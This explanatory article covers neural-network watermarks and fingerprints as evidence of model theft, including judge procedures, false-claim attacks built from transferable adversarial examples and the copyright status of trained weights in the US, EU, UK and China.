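In DAWN, the owner publishes a hash of the model on a time-stamped board, then a hash of each customer's trigger set, linked to that model. As a customer sends more queries, the owner can register longer versions of the set.

Suppose the owner suspects that customer 17 has trained a copy and opened a rival service. The owner gives the judge the address of that service and, confidentially, the owner's model and customer 17's trigger set. The judge then does the following:

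1. Hash the trigger set and find the matching record on the board.
2. Hash the owner's model and confirm that the record refers to it.
3. Confirm that the model's hash appeared before the trigger set's.
4. Send the triggers to the rival's service and check that enough answers match.
5. Run the triggers through the owner's model and confirm that its normal answers differ from the chosen ones.

The owner loses if any of the five steps fails. If all succeed, the rival can contest the verdict only by handing over its own model. The judge checks that this model gives the same answers to the triggers as the public service, hashes the model, and looks for the hash on the board. If the rival's hash appeared there before the owner's, the judge rules that the rival's model is an original.

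A date on the board shows who registered first, but that person may not have trained the model first. An honest developer who never registered cannot use this defence, and a thief who registers a stolen file before its owner does will win under this rule.

The five steps also let an owner invent a trigger set after the event, because the judge compares the trigger set's date with that of the owner's model but never with that of the rival's. An owner who registered a model years ago could query a new competitor's model, collect answers that differ from the old model's, register them as a customer's trigger set and pass every step. Szyller and colleagues warn about this kind of selection, but their rules do not prevent it. The judge should also require the trigger set's record to predate the rival's service. An honest owner who registers promptly can meet that condition, because the customer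 must collect the answers before training a copy on them.

### A dispute under GENIE

Bachina and colleagues bring in the judge much earlier, before training. An owner who wants to mark a model with GENIE sends the judge the network data, such as a map of who knows whom. The judge makes the trigger set, posts its hash on a time-stamped board, and gives the set to the owner, who trains it into the model. Bachina and colleagues compare this step to registering a patent.

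In a dispute, the accused sends the judge its model, and the owner sends the trigger set with hashes of the files. The judge checks the files against the hashes and looks for the trigger set on the board. If the board has no record of it, the owner loses without a test. Otherwise the judge calculates the threshold, runs the triggers through the accused's model and compares the score with the threshold.

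The owner never chooses the triggers, so this procedure stops a claimant from inventing a set later and from designing a dishonest one earlier. But the owner needs a trusted judge long before any dispute and has to show the judge data that may be sensitive. The accused also has to hand over its model file, and could send a different model from the one it sells. The judge in DAWN guards against that by comparing the submitted model's outputs with those of the service, and a judge using GENIE could do the same.

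### When there are two watermarks

A thief can also take a marked model and train a second trigger set into it. The model then matches both the thief's trigger set and the owner's, because it was trained on both.

Adi and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models that had been marked from the start of training. They added a rival set of 100 new images, using as many passes through the data as for the original set, and then fine-tuned all the layers, with and without first resetting the last one. Agreement with the original set rose, while agreement with the rival set fell sharply. A judge could test a disputed model by training it further and seeing which mark fades. But the owner's advantage comes from having marked the model from the start. If the owner had added the mark to a finished model, as the thief did, there would be little reason to expect one mark to outlast the other.

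In hyperdimensional classifiers, Poursiami and colleagues found that a rival's marks are easy to add and weaken the owner's mark more than in conventional networks. But when the owner's mark became too weak to verify, the classifier's accuracy also dropped by 10 to 42 percentage points. Bachina and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in one of their tests. After about 20 passes of training on a rival set, the stolen model did well on both marks and on its ordinary task. After about 250, the owner's mark had fallen below the threshold, but the model had lost more than 10 per cent of its performance, the most they assume a thief would accept.

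Lee and colleagues think a judge can break the stalemate simply by asking each side for a working model that has no watermark and is about as accurate as the disputed one. The owner can produce the model from before it was marked, but the thief only ever had the marked version. They argue that a thief who had managed to remove the owner's mark would have deployed the cleaned model, and there would be no dispute. Courts could borrow this test from image watermarking, where it is common to ask a claimant for the unmarked original.

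Under the proposal, owners who mark a model from the start, as Adi and colleagues' results favour, would have to train a second, unmarked model just to keep as evidence. Lee and colleagues' own attacks also weaken the proposal, because they removed marks from every scheme tested. A thief can remove the owner's mark and then add a new one, which Lee and colleagues regard as the more realistic threat.

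The test can also go wrong when the accused is innocent, because it was designed to tell an owner from a thief. Suppose a company invents a trigger set to fit an independent competitor's model. The company passes because it has a working model that does not match the invented triggers, while the competitor fails because its only model matches all of them. A judge should therefore check the dates of both trigger sets before asking anyone for a clean model.

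### Proving it more than once

Adi and colleagues call their basic scheme privately verifiable, because the judge has to see the marking key, and a leaked key lets a thief remove the mark. Chain & Hash has a worse version of this weakness, because the judge needs the whole set of questions to compute even one reply, so a single demonstration discloses the entire chain.

An owner can plant several trigger sets and reveal one in each dispute, but the sets must be unrelated, and the owner will eventually run out of them. Adi and colleagues choose their trigger images and labels at random, partly so that revealing some triggers gives away nothing about the rest.

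They outline a publicly verifiable version that can be used any number of times. It relies on a zero-knowledge argument, a procedure by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner would prove that the secret triggers open the published commitments and that the suspect model gives the chosen labels for enough of the triggers.

A person has to look at each trigger to confirm that its label is wrong, which is impossible while the trigger is secret. Adi and colleagues get around this by having the owner commit to 4n triggers and open about half. A hash of all the commitments decides which half, so the owner cannot choose. Anyone can inspect the opened triggers, and the owner trains only the unopened ones into the model.

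With n = 40, the owner commits to 160 triggers and opens about 80. A cheat who had included more than 40 correctly labelled photographs would need the hash to open none of them, and the chance of that is below one in 10^12. The inspection does not rule out 40 or fewer. If 40 of the 80 unopened triggers had correct labels, an accurate independent model would match nearly all of those and about four of the others, or around 55 per cent in total, so the low thresholds that suit random labels would be unsafe. Committing to 400 triggers would reduce the independent model's agreement to about 28 per cent, assuming 40 correct labels among 200 unopened triggers.

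The zero-knowledge step also needs the suspect model's file, because both sides express the test as a logical circuit that contains the model. The method therefore suits a model that is public or already before a court, but not one that can only be queried through a rival's service. In 2018 Adi and colleagues left a practically efficient version as an open problem.

### The MPAI specification

MPAI (2026), an international non-profit body that develops standards for AI-based data coding, published the draft specification *Neural Network Watermarking – Technologies* for comment in February. It approved the final version in May and decided to submit it to IEEE, the engineering association, for adoption without changes. IEEE's *Neural Network Traceability (MPAI-NNT)* (2026), published in June, is an adopted version of an earlier MPAI standard for measuring how well watermarks work.

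The new MPAI specification applies those measurements to three methods, including the trigger sets of Adi and colleagues. The testers measure how much the mark changes the model's performance, how well it survives changes to the model, and how much computing it takes. On two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the trigger set changed the error rate by 7 per cent of its original value at the standard setting and lengthened training by about 63 per cent. All the triggers still matched after ten further passes of training. Setting half of the smaller network's parameters to zero cut agreement to 30 per cent, but also raised the network's error rate by 161 per cent.

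MPAI treats a trigger-set mark as recovered when agreement exceeds 40 per cent, without deriving that figure from a false positive rate. In an earlier requirements document, however, MPAI asked testers to count false alarms on unmarked networks. That document also described marks that identify the owner and customer, and listed "protocol attacks", in which someone adds a second mark or makes the result ambiguous.

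The 2026 specification leaves most of that dispute unresolved. It mentions a test of overwriting for trigger sets but gives no result. It also "does not consider the use of cryptographic tools", so it has no commitments, register of dates or procedure for a judge to follow. An owner who complies with it still has to arrange a dated commitment separately, before the first rival model appears.

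## Can a dishonest owner still win against a model that was never copied?

A dated commitment shows that the owner's list existed before the rival's model did, but not that the owner chose the list honestly. A dishonest owner can look for triggers that almost any good model for the task will label the way the owner has chosen, register them, and wait for a competitor to accuse.

Liu and colleagues worked out how a dishonest owner can win against a model that was never copied, and they call this a false claim. They surveyed 16 watermarks and fingerprints and argue that the method works against any scheme that tests a model by running it on a trigger set.

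### Pictures that fool most models

The accuser starts from adversarial examples. To make one from a photograph of a frog, the accuser works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would lower a classifier's confidence in "frog", shifts every pixel slightly in that direction, and repeats. Liu and colleagues did this 100 times and changed no pixel by more than 16 brightness levels (out of 255) in total, so a person still sees a frog.

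These pictures often fool models the accuser has never seen, probably because models trained on similar data come to rely on similar features. Researchers call this transfer and can't fully predict when it happens. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) discusses a 2017 conjecture that such pictures transfer between any two models that are accurate but easily fooled. The researchers who proposed it found that it did not hold in general.

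An accuser can improve the odds by training several practice models and altering each picture to fool all of them together. The accuser changes the pixels to increase

loss on the accuser's own model + average loss on the practice models

where the loss measures how far a model's answer is from "frog". This produces an untargeted example, which gets whatever wrong label the models drift towards. If the accuser needs a particular wrong label, such as "truck", the loss measures the distance from "truck" and the accuser decreases it. The result is a targeted example, which usually transfers less well.

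A false claim then takes five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, with no watermark, and a few practice models.
2. Alter 100 photographs until the models agree on a wrong label for each.
3. Commit to the photographs, the labels and the classifier on a time-stamped board.
4. Wait for somebody else to release a model for the same task.
5. Accuse them of copying.

A dishonest owner can pass all of the judge's checks against a competitor's model that was never copied. The revealed triggers and labels match a commitment made before the competitor's model existed, every label is wrong, and both models give the assigned labels for most of the triggers. The early date doesn't protect the competitor, because the owner only needs to know what task the competitor's model will do.

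The binomial sum doesn't help either, because it is valid only if the labels were chosen without regard to how models tend to answer. If each label is drawn at random from ten classes, the chance of 94 or more matches in 100 is about one in 10^85. But this accuser chose labels that independent models were already likely to give, so the true chance of a match on each trigger may be over 90 per cent instead of 10.

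Adversarial frontier stitching is even easier to abuse because it gives its trigger inputs their true labels. The accuser can submit easy photographs with correct labels, and every accurate model will match them.

### The experiments

Liu and colleagues tested six schemes with trigger sets of 100 inputs: Adi and colleagues' scheme, Jia and colleagues' scheme, near-invisible marks, DAWN, a fingerprint made from adversarial examples, and dataset inference. Dataset inference checks whether a suspect model treats the owner's private training pictures differently from public ones.

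For both CIFAR-10 and ten classes of ImageNet, the accuser's model and the innocent suspect had different network designs and were trained on separate sets of pictures with no overlap. The accuser also had ten practice models for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet.

The third target was Amazon's Rekognition, a real product that can label the faces in a picture as male or female. The researchers knew nothing about its design or training data. They trained their own classifier on CelebA, a public set of celebrity faces, and used two practice models.

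The table gives the share of false triggers that the innocent model matched. The brackets show the mixed threshold (the average score of independent models and copies) and then the extracted threshold (the score of the weakest copy).

| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (ten classes) | Faces (Rekognition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | 94.3% (29.0, 48.0) | 72.6% (23.5, 32.0) | 68.4% (42.4, 59.0) |
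| Entangled triggers | 69.3% (32.9, 64.0) | 87.6% (37.5, 63.0) | 68.0% (2.9, 2.0) |
| Near-invisible marks | 94.3% (61.5, 100) | 72.6% (65.0, 100) | 68.4% (55.5, 56.0) |
| DAWN | 69.3% (38.5, 76.0) | 87.6% (42.5, 82.0) | 68.0% (26.0, 45.0) |
| Adversarial-example fingerprint | 94.3% (57.5, 87.0) | 72.6% (30.0, 46.0) | 68.4% (28.5, 36.0) |

All 15 false claims beat the mixed threshold, and 12 beat the extracted one. The paper states that only the near-invisible marks withstand the extracted threshold, but by its own figures DAWN also does on CIFAR-10, where the false claim scores 69.3 per cent against a threshold of 76. The false claim against the near-invisible marks succeeds on faces and fails only on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the threshold is 100 per cent and no score can exceed it.

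The 15 results are also less varied than they look. The researchers attacked three schemes with untargeted examples and the other two with targeted ones, so the schemes in each group share one set of scores. This suggests that the result for Adi and colleagues' scheme comes from altered photographs, not from the abstract images that the scheme uses. Altered abstract images might transfer better or worse.

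Passing the 42.4 per cent threshold means little for Rekognition, because a model that guessed between two labels would match about half of a randomly labelled trigger set and would pass 93 per cent of the time. Rekognition's error rate is more telling. A good service should almost never give a clear photograph of a face the wrong one of two labels, but Rekognition did so for 68 per cent of the altered faces. In five examples that the researchers print, Rekognition was at least 99.8 per cent confident that the original face was female, and between 88.3 and 99.9 per cent confident that the altered face was male.

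Dataset inference did badly even when the accuser was honest. On CIFAR-10, innocent models scored 90, above the weakest copy's 72.8, because the method gives high scores to any model trained on similar data. The results on faces give a cleaner comparison, since an honest test on Rekognition scored 0.0 and a dishonest one scored 99.9.

The attack takes little time. The ten practice models for CIFAR-10 take three hours, at 18 minutes each, and making the triggers took another 14 minutes. The accuser's own model can be mediocre, since one with 75.0 per cent accuracy beat every mixed threshold against a CIFAR-10 suspect with 86.3 per cent.

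The accuser needs training data similar to the suspect's. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may protect valuable models trained on rare or private data, but they did not test that case.

### Would a higher threshold stop it?

A rule requiring 90 per cent agreement would have blocked the ImageNet claim at 72.6 per cent and the Rekognition claim at 68.4 per cent, but not the CIFAR-10 claim at 94.3 per cent. The protection also depends on the competitor having chosen a different network design from the accuser's, as the next table shows.

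| Suspect compared with the accuser's model | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | ImageNet, untargeted | ImageNet, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different design, different pictures | 94.3% | 69.3% | 72.6% | 87.6% |
| Same design, different pictures | 98.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Different design, same pictures | 99.0% | 78.3% | 84.6% | 89.0% |

When the suspect model has the same design, all four claims pass a 90 per cent rule. This is realistic because many developers start from the same few published designs, and a patient accuser could prepare a trigger set for each.

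The rule would also miss most of the weakest real copies. In 12 of the 15 combinations of scheme and dataset, the innocent model in the false claim scored higher than the weakest real copy in an honest claim, so no threshold could flag that copy without also flagging the innocent model. A judge therefore has to look at where the triggers came from.

### Letting the judge choose

The judge can make the trigger set and send it to the owner, as in GENIE. If the triggers depend on the model, the owner has to send the model to the judge first.

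This removes the accuser's opportunity to cheat, but every owner then has to go through the judge for every model released, though few of them will ever be disputed. Liu and colleagues warn in their conference talk that the judge becomes a bottleneck. Fingerprints avoid this delay because the owner only has to register the finished model, and the judge can make the triggers if a dispute arises. Having the judge make the triggers doesn't suit DAWN, where customers' own queries become the triggers, or dataset inference, where the owner can tamper with the training data beforehand.

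In a simpler version, the owner would submit the images and the judge would pick a wrong label for each at random. An owner who had altered a frog image to look like a truck would gain nothing, because the judge would choose "truck" only one time in nine. Whatever images the owner chose, a ten-label model that was never copied would match 50 or more of 100 triggers about once in 10^21 tests.

The judge has to draw each trigger's label separately. If all the triggers shared one label, as in the entangled scheme, the accuser would win whenever the judge drew the label that an independent model already tended to give the pictures. The method also fails for photographs with only two possible labels, because there is only one wrong label to draw. And a thief who fine-tunes the model can quickly weaken a watermark made of randomly labelled triggers.

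Picking the labels with a hash avoids the need for a judge, but Liu and colleagues still managed to attack DAWN, which uses a keyed hash. DAWN simplifies each picture before hashing it so that tiny changes don't affect the label. Otherwise, a customer could expose the false answers by sending two nearly identical pictures and comparing the results. This simplification lets an accuser look up the label that the hash assigns to a photograph, then alter the photograph so that a model is more likely to give it that label. Over 88 per cent of the altered pictures kept their original label under the hash, and an accuser can discard the others.

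A hash of every pixel in the final list would prevent this. The accuser could still generate many lists, test each on the practice models and register the best. This search can be done before the competitor's model exists, so a date on the list doesn't prevent it. The threshold has to be high enough that the search is very unlikely to succeed.

### Trying the triggers on innocent models

The judge can also train some independent models and run the accuser's triggers on them. If those models also match, the triggers can't distinguish copies from innocent models, and the judge rejects the claim. Liu and colleagues consider this effective for every scheme. It takes some computing, but the judge can reuse the models in many disputes.

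As the paper describes it, the judge rejects the claim only if the triggers flag all of the judge's independent models as stolen. This seems too lenient, since an accuser could prepare triggers that fool most models but reliably fail on a few. It would be safer to reject the claim if the triggers flag even one of them. An honest owner would rarely lose under that rule, provided the false positive rate is low.

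The judge's models also have to resemble the suspect model. In the ImageNet experiment, the match rate for untargeted triggers was 93.7 per cent on a model with the accuser's design and 72.6 per cent on a model with a different one, so a judge who trained only one design could misjudge how widely the triggers transfer. The judge also needs suitable training data. In a dispute over medical scans, for example, only the two companies may have it. If the network takes weeks to train, a reasonable sample of independent models may be unaffordable.

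An accuser who brings many disputes can learn about the judge's models from the verdicts, or train copies of them, and then make triggers that fail on those models but work on others. Liu and colleagues propose limiting the number of claims or charging for them, which would hardly affect honest owners because disputes are rare.

This check works only with dated commitments. Without dates, the accuser can query the competitor's finished model and make triggers that fool only that model. The judge's independent models would then score low, as they should for a genuine watermark. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a time-stamp, so the false claims they tested would be easier to make in practice than in their experiments.

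### Proving how the triggers were made

The accuser could also prove that the triggers came from the proper procedure by using verifiable computation, which produces a short proof that a program ran correctly. Others can check the proof without rerunning the program.

Such a proof doesn't help with watermarks, because the dishonest step is choosing the images. An accuser can choose altered photographs and then validly prove every later step. A program calculates a fingerprint from the finished model, but an accuser could train the model so that the program produces triggers that transfer to models that were never copied. The proof would therefore have to cover the training too, which Liu and colleagues think would take an overwhelming amount of computation. The same trick might work when a judge calculates the fingerprint from a model that the accuser supplied.

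DAWN's possible remedy is for customers to sign their queries so that the owner can't alter them later. Signing each query would add a lot of overhead, so customers would sign a periodic summary. An owner could still collude with a customer who signs altered pictures. Liu and colleagues suggest punishing the customer whose signed queries led to the accusation, but admit that this may be unrealistic.

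The judge in a DAWN dispute can also check that the accuser's own model answers the triggers normally, not with the chosen answers. A false trigger fails this check at first because it fools the accuser's model too. The accuser can then pass the check by training the model further on the altered pictures with their true labels. This would also defeat the proposal of Lee and colleagues that each side produce a clean model, because the accuser could supply one that ignores the triggers, while the innocent competitor has only a model that matches them.

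An accused developer can offer evidence of their own training. In a method called proof-of-learning, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model and the data used between them, so that a judge can repeat parts of the training. Liu and colleagues criticise it as a way to prove theft, partly because such records can be forged with less computation than the original training took, as three of them had earlier helped to show. Proof-of-learning could still help an innocent developer, but an extracted model also has a genuine training history, so the judge would have to check where the training labels came from.

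### Hardening the accused model

A developer can make false claims harder through adversarial training, which means repeatedly altering pictures to fool the model during training and teaching it their true labels. When Liu and colleagues tried this on the CIFAR-10 suspect, its agreement with the false triggers fell from 94.3 to 32.5 per cent. Its accuracy also fell, from 86.3 to 83.1 per cent, and adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

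A score of 32.5 per cent is above the mixed threshold of 29.0 for the scheme of Adi and colleagues, so the owner of the hardened model would lose that case. The owner would win against the near-invisible marks and the fingerprint, whose thresholds are 61.5 and 57.5. An accuser could also alter the pictures more strongly, although a judge might then notice. The main objection is that the innocent party would have to bear the burden of hardening before knowing whether anyone will ever accuse them.

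Głuch and colleagues prove that every classification task allows at least one of three things: a watermark, a defence against adversarial inputs, or a transferable attack. Their watermark must satisfy a condition called uniqueness, which means that a developer who never used the owner's model can answer the triggers correctly. A transferable attack produces inputs that look ordinary and fool every developer with comparable resources. Where such an attack exists, no developer can meet the uniqueness condition, so the task has no watermark in their sense.

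They use advanced encryption to construct a task for which such an attack exists, so the example is weak evidence about ordinary tasks such as recognising frogs in photographs. They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that if the attacker can use an amount of computation T, about T² is enough to build a defence whenever one exists. For a developer facing a well-funded accuser, that could be far more than ordinary adversarial training needs, which is 3 to 30 times the computation of standard training.

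### False claims against fingerprints

*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to fingerprints that don't rely on wrong answers. These methods run two models on the same inputs and treat them as related if their responses are close enough. The accuser reverses the usual way of altering pictures, making them so easy that every model gives the right answer with extreme confidence, so unrelated models look alike.

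The attack was tested against three methods for detecting copies, using classifiers of dog breeds and flowers. It clearly worked against ModelDiff. The distance between independent models fell from 0.131 to 0.093 on dogs, below the average of 0.108 for real copies, and the result on flowers was similar. The evidence that it works against Zest is weaker. The distance fell from 0.177 to 0.114, but real copies averaged 0.095, so a careful threshold might still tell them apart. SAC could barely distinguish copies from independent models even before the attack.

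Shao and colleagues' remedy is to register a target in advance, such as a small logo of 256 black and white squares. The owner alters the test pictures until the model's responses spell out the logo, and a suspect model passes if it gets at most 80 squares wrong. With random test pictures, a model would pass about once in a billion tries. That figure doesn't cover a dishonest owner who tunes the pictures on several independent models. They tested that separately and found that the other models' error rates hardly changed.

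It is usually harder to make independently trained models agree on a particular answer than to make them err in any way. In one ImageNet experiment, however, the targeted triggers scored 87.6 per cent and the untargeted ones 72.6. Liu and colleagues, who ran it, attribute this to the untargeted pictures pushing different models towards different wrong labels.

No independent model passed in 144 tests of the new method. But the tests reused 48 models that all derive from four originals, so they are much weaker evidence than tests on 144 separate models would be.

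False accusations become easier when many developers build on the same public model. *SWAP* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Developers adapt it by training only a soft prompt, a small set of extra numbers that is typically under 0.1 per cent of the model's size. Adversarial examples made on the public CLIP model also fooled independently adapted versions at high rates, so an accuser doesn't need to train practice models. Two fingerprinting methods also failed without any cheating, giving a similarity or detection score of 100 per cent to soft prompts trained separately on different pictures.

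SWAP adds four made-up classes and trains the prompt to rank them in a secret order without changing the ordinary label. But four classes have only 24 possible orders, and a dishonest owner might register the order that public CLIP already gives. Even if a judge drew the order at random, an innocent prompt that always ranked the classes the same way would still have a 1 in 24 chance of matching.

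### Language models

Most of this evidence concerns classifiers, but the same weakness can arise with text. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* describes a fingerprint called TRAP, in which the owner searches for a string of characters that makes one model give a pre-defined answer while others answer at random. A dishonest owner could instead find and register a string that draws the same answer from several companies' models. This would apply Liu and colleagues' method to text, and its success would depend on how well such strings transfer to models that don't exist yet.

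Chain & Hash makes a false claim harder to win because a hash picks the replies. But Russinovich and colleagues accept a claim after only two matches in ten, and an accuser who could search for questions that fit one finished model could also search for questions that most assistants answer alike. The accuser could register those questions before a competitor's model appeared, so a dated hash would not expose the trick. A judge could require eight matches in ten or test the questions on a few unrelated assistants.

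Some false claims against language models are easier to answer. *iSeal* (2025) objects that when fingerprints are taken from a finished model, anyone who can query it can extract similar features and claim to own it. A commitment dated before the model's release defeats that claim. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) concedes that a malicious user could train their own mark into somebody else's model, but argues that a claimant would also need evidence such as training records, compute logs or electricity bills. The real developer has those records, so they would help the developer more than a claimant who only added a mark.

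### Registering thousands of lists

An owner can also cheat without altering any pictures, by registering many honest-looking lists and revealing only the one that happens to match. *MeMark* (2026), which describes a watermark for networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, warns that registering many keys raises the chance that one will later match another model.

The size of the problem depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 14 matches out of 50, a random list for a ten-label task has about a 1 in 3,500 chance of reaching it against a given innocent model. An owner who had registered 10,000 lists would have, on average, about three that reached the threshold against any new, innocent competitor, each with a valid date and randomly drawn labels. Raising the threshold to 20 matches would cut the chance that even one list reached it to less than 1 in 4,000.

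A judge who knows how many lists an owner has registered can adjust the threshold for that number. But an owner can register lists under other names, and a hash on a public board doesn't reveal who made it. The commitment should therefore include the owner's identity, as it does in Liu and colleagues' version. A fee for each registration would make thousands of spare lists expensive, while an honest owner would pay for only a few.

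## Does copyright protect a trained model, and what else could a claim rest on?

Suppose a judge drew the trigger labels at random, the owner's commitment predates the rival's service, and the rival's model matches 95 of 100 triggers. The owner can still lose even if the judge accepts that the rival copied the model, because copying is lawful unless a law or a promise forbids it, and it is far from clear that any law forbids copying a file of trained weights.

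### What a copyright claimant has to show

A claimant has to show that copyright protects the work, that they own the rights in it, and that the defendant copied its protected expression. Expression is the particular form an author gives to an idea, not the idea itself or the work's function.

Trigger-set agreement is relevant only to whether the model was copied. Copyright does not stop anyone from producing the same thing independently, so the claimant must show that the defendant copied the claimant's work. Defendants rarely admit this, so the claimant usually has to point to the defendant's access to the work and to similarities that independent effort would not explain. High agreement on randomly labelled triggers is such a similarity.

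The trigger test detects copying of a model's trained parameters, which lawyers usually call weights, and these are the part whose protection is in doubt. As Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* explains, a model usually consists of a short run file, which sets out the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers), and a much larger file of weights. The run file is ordinary software, and copyright in it raises no special difficulty. But the owner trains the trigger answers into the weights. A thief can load those weights into a run file that somebody else wrote, and the model will match every trigger without containing any of the owner's code. A developer who steals the code and trains new weights will match only by chance.

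A match does not establish ownership either, because a thief can add a trigger set to a stolen model and record a date for it too. Ownership depends on who wrote the work, on employment contracts and assignments, and, if the company started from someone else's open model, on how much it added.

An owner might try to avoid the problem by claiming copyright in the mark. The labels are a poor candidate because copyright requires an author's choice. Drawing labels at random leaves no room for one, which is also why chance matches are easy to calculate. The mark of Krauß and colleagues is a better candidate because their network produces a chosen picture when the owner runs it backwards. If a person drew the picture, a copy of the weights arguably contains a copy of the drawing. Even if a court accepted this argument, the owner would have a right only in the drawing, not in the classifier.

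### The United States

American copyright requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court refused copyright in a picture because the applicant, Stephen Thaler, had named a machine as its only author. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear the case (Karim, 2026, *Stealing the mind of a machine*). The ruling does not settle whether copyright protects a model's weights, because a developer would name people as the authors. The US Copyright Office will register the parts of a machine-made work that a person selected, arranged or modified with enough creativity, according to *Whose AI Is It Anyway?* by Chiruvolu, Kirk and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Skadden.

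Developers select the training pictures, design the network and decide when to stop training, but nobody selects any of the 25 million numbers in a ResNet-50. 廖 (2026), in *论作为独立财产保护的人工智能模型参数*, a Chinese article that argues for a new property right in model parameters, compares the developer to someone who throws in red crayons in the hope of getting an apple, where the crayons help but do not determine the drawing.

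The developer cannot base a copyright claim on the cost of training. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the alphabetical listings in a telephone directory lacked the small amount of creativity that copyright requires, however much work went into compiling them.

The other objection is that weights do a job and express nothing. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes systems, processes and methods of operation. McCabe (2026), a former corporate intellectual property lawyer, traces the exclusion in *Shadow Derivatives* through four cases:

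- In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system gave no exclusive right to the system.
- In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), an appeals court told judges to filter out ideas, processes, public-domain material and anything dictated by efficiency before comparing two programs.
- In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), another appeals court held that a spreadsheet's menu commands were a method of operation.
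- In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Google's reuse of declarations from the Java programming language was fair use.

McCabe concludes that copyright leaves weights unowned by design. *Google v. Oracle* supports this less strongly than the other three, because the Court assumed that the declarations were copyrightable and decided only that Google's use of them was fair. McCabe also argues directly only against the idea that weights are a derivative work, meaning an adaptation of earlier protected material. But if weights express nothing, they can hardly be an original work either.

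Chang (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion in a Taiwanese master's thesis, *Copyright-Related Legal Considerations for Large Language Model Weights*. Chang argues that weights are original expression in a fixed form, and that US law can treat them as literary works, the category that includes computer programs. Chang also argues that fine-tuned weights are a derivative work of the weights they started from. If a court agreed, someone who stole a model could not escape liability by fine-tuning it.

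The statute gives Chang's side some support, because it defines a computer program as a set of statements or instructions for use in a computer to bring about a certain result. McCabe argues against protection by quoting a legal scholar's remark that weights "function solely as machine-readable instructions", but that remark comes close to the statutory definition of something that copyright does protect. McCabe also argues that nobody can read weights as expression, but nobody reads compiled software either, and copyright covers that. Compiled software, however, is a mechanical translation of source code that a person wrote, and weights have no such text behind them. The dispute therefore depends more on authorship than on readability, and the developer's case is weakest on authorship.

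### The European Union

Copyright in the EU also requires a natural person as author. Wolters Kluwer sets out three obstacles to protecting a model's weights. First, the weights are numbers, not text in a programming language. Second, no programmer controls which numbers training produces. Third, each weight has a technical function that a developer can express only as that number, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *BSA* that a component is not original where its technical function dictates its form.

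Wolters Kluwer considers the functional obstacle the hardest to overcome, but it may be easier than it looks. Training the same network twice from different random starting values produces different weights but about equally accurate models, so function does not dictate the weights. However, the differences come from chance rather than a person's choices, which raises the question of authorship again.

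EU Directive 96/9 creates a second right, which doesn't require creativity. It protects the maker of a database who has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting its contents. For 15 years, the maker can stop others from taking or reusing a substantial part of those contents. Only people and companies based in the EU can hold this right, so most of the largest AI developers could not rely on it for models they make elsewhere.

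To qualify as a database, the weights must be a collection of independent items that are systematically arranged and individually accessible. In *OPAP*, a case about football fixtures, the Court of Justice required that the items be separable without losing their informative value. A single weight out of 25 million seems to have none. Wolters Kluwer cites *Verlag Esterbauer* as a counterargument. In that case, the Court treated a topographical map as a database and judged the value of an extracted item by its use to any interested third party. The Court applied this test to the extracted items, so demand for the whole weights file doesn't meet it. A hiker can use one point from a map, but it is hard to think of anyone who could use one weight.

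The investment requirement is a bigger problem. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill*, the Court counted money spent on finding and collecting existing items, but not money spent on creating them. Training creates the weights. Wolters Kluwer answers that the numbers already exist in the abstract and in the training data, so training only collects and organises them. But dates also exist before anyone schedules football matches on them, and the Court still refused to count the cost of drawing up fixture lists. Wolters Kluwer more plausibly suggests that the weights are a structured presentation of the information in the training data, and the directive recognises investment in presentation.

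If the database right did apply, according to Wolters Kluwer it would cover a fine-tuned copy as long as a substantial part of the original database remained in it. That would be difficult to prove with triggers. Fine-tuning every layer changes almost every weight slightly, and a 60 per cent agreement rate measures how the model behaves, not the share of its original weights that survived.

### The United Kingdom

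Since 1988, British law has had a rule that could solve the authorship problem. It gives copyright to works that a computer generates without a human author, and it treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation as the author. For a trained model, that would presumably be the developer, who would still have to persuade a court that the weights are a literary work, as a program is, and that a work without a human author can be original. Chiruvolu and colleagues say the rule's scope is significantly debated.

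On 18 March 2026, the government proposed abolishing the rule because copyright exists "to encourage and reward human creativity". The proposal does not change the law, but an owner would be unwise to rely long term on a right the government wants to remove.

No court in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to have decided whether copyright or the database right covers trained weights. The most relevant decision comes from Beijing.

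### Douyin v. Yiruike

On 15 June 2020, the video app Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, added an effect that turns a user's face into a manga character in real time. Its developers had artists draw manga characters, paired the drawings with real faces, trained a model on the pairs and adjusted it repeatedly. On 4 August, the company Yiruike added a "girl manga" effect to its camera app, B612, and the results looked very similar.

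Douyin's operator sued for copyright infringement and unfair competition and asked for more than 5 million yuan. The trial court found unfair competition, awarded 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs, and dismissed the other claims. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the judgment on 31 March 2025. The fullest official account is in *科技法治典型案例集*, a collection of technology cases from a Beijing Communist Party office (中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室). The Beijing High People's Court supplied the text.

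The courts found that Yiruike had used the architecture and parameters of Douyin's model. They reasoned from three kinds of evidence:

1. Yiruike could have got at the model, because Douyin's effect was already on the market.
2. Technical experts compared the two models and found their architecture, convolutional-layer data, resolution and activation functions highly similar. A convolutional layer slides small grids of numbers across a picture to detect patterns, and an activation function is the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. The two effects also produced similar pictures, down to the flaws.
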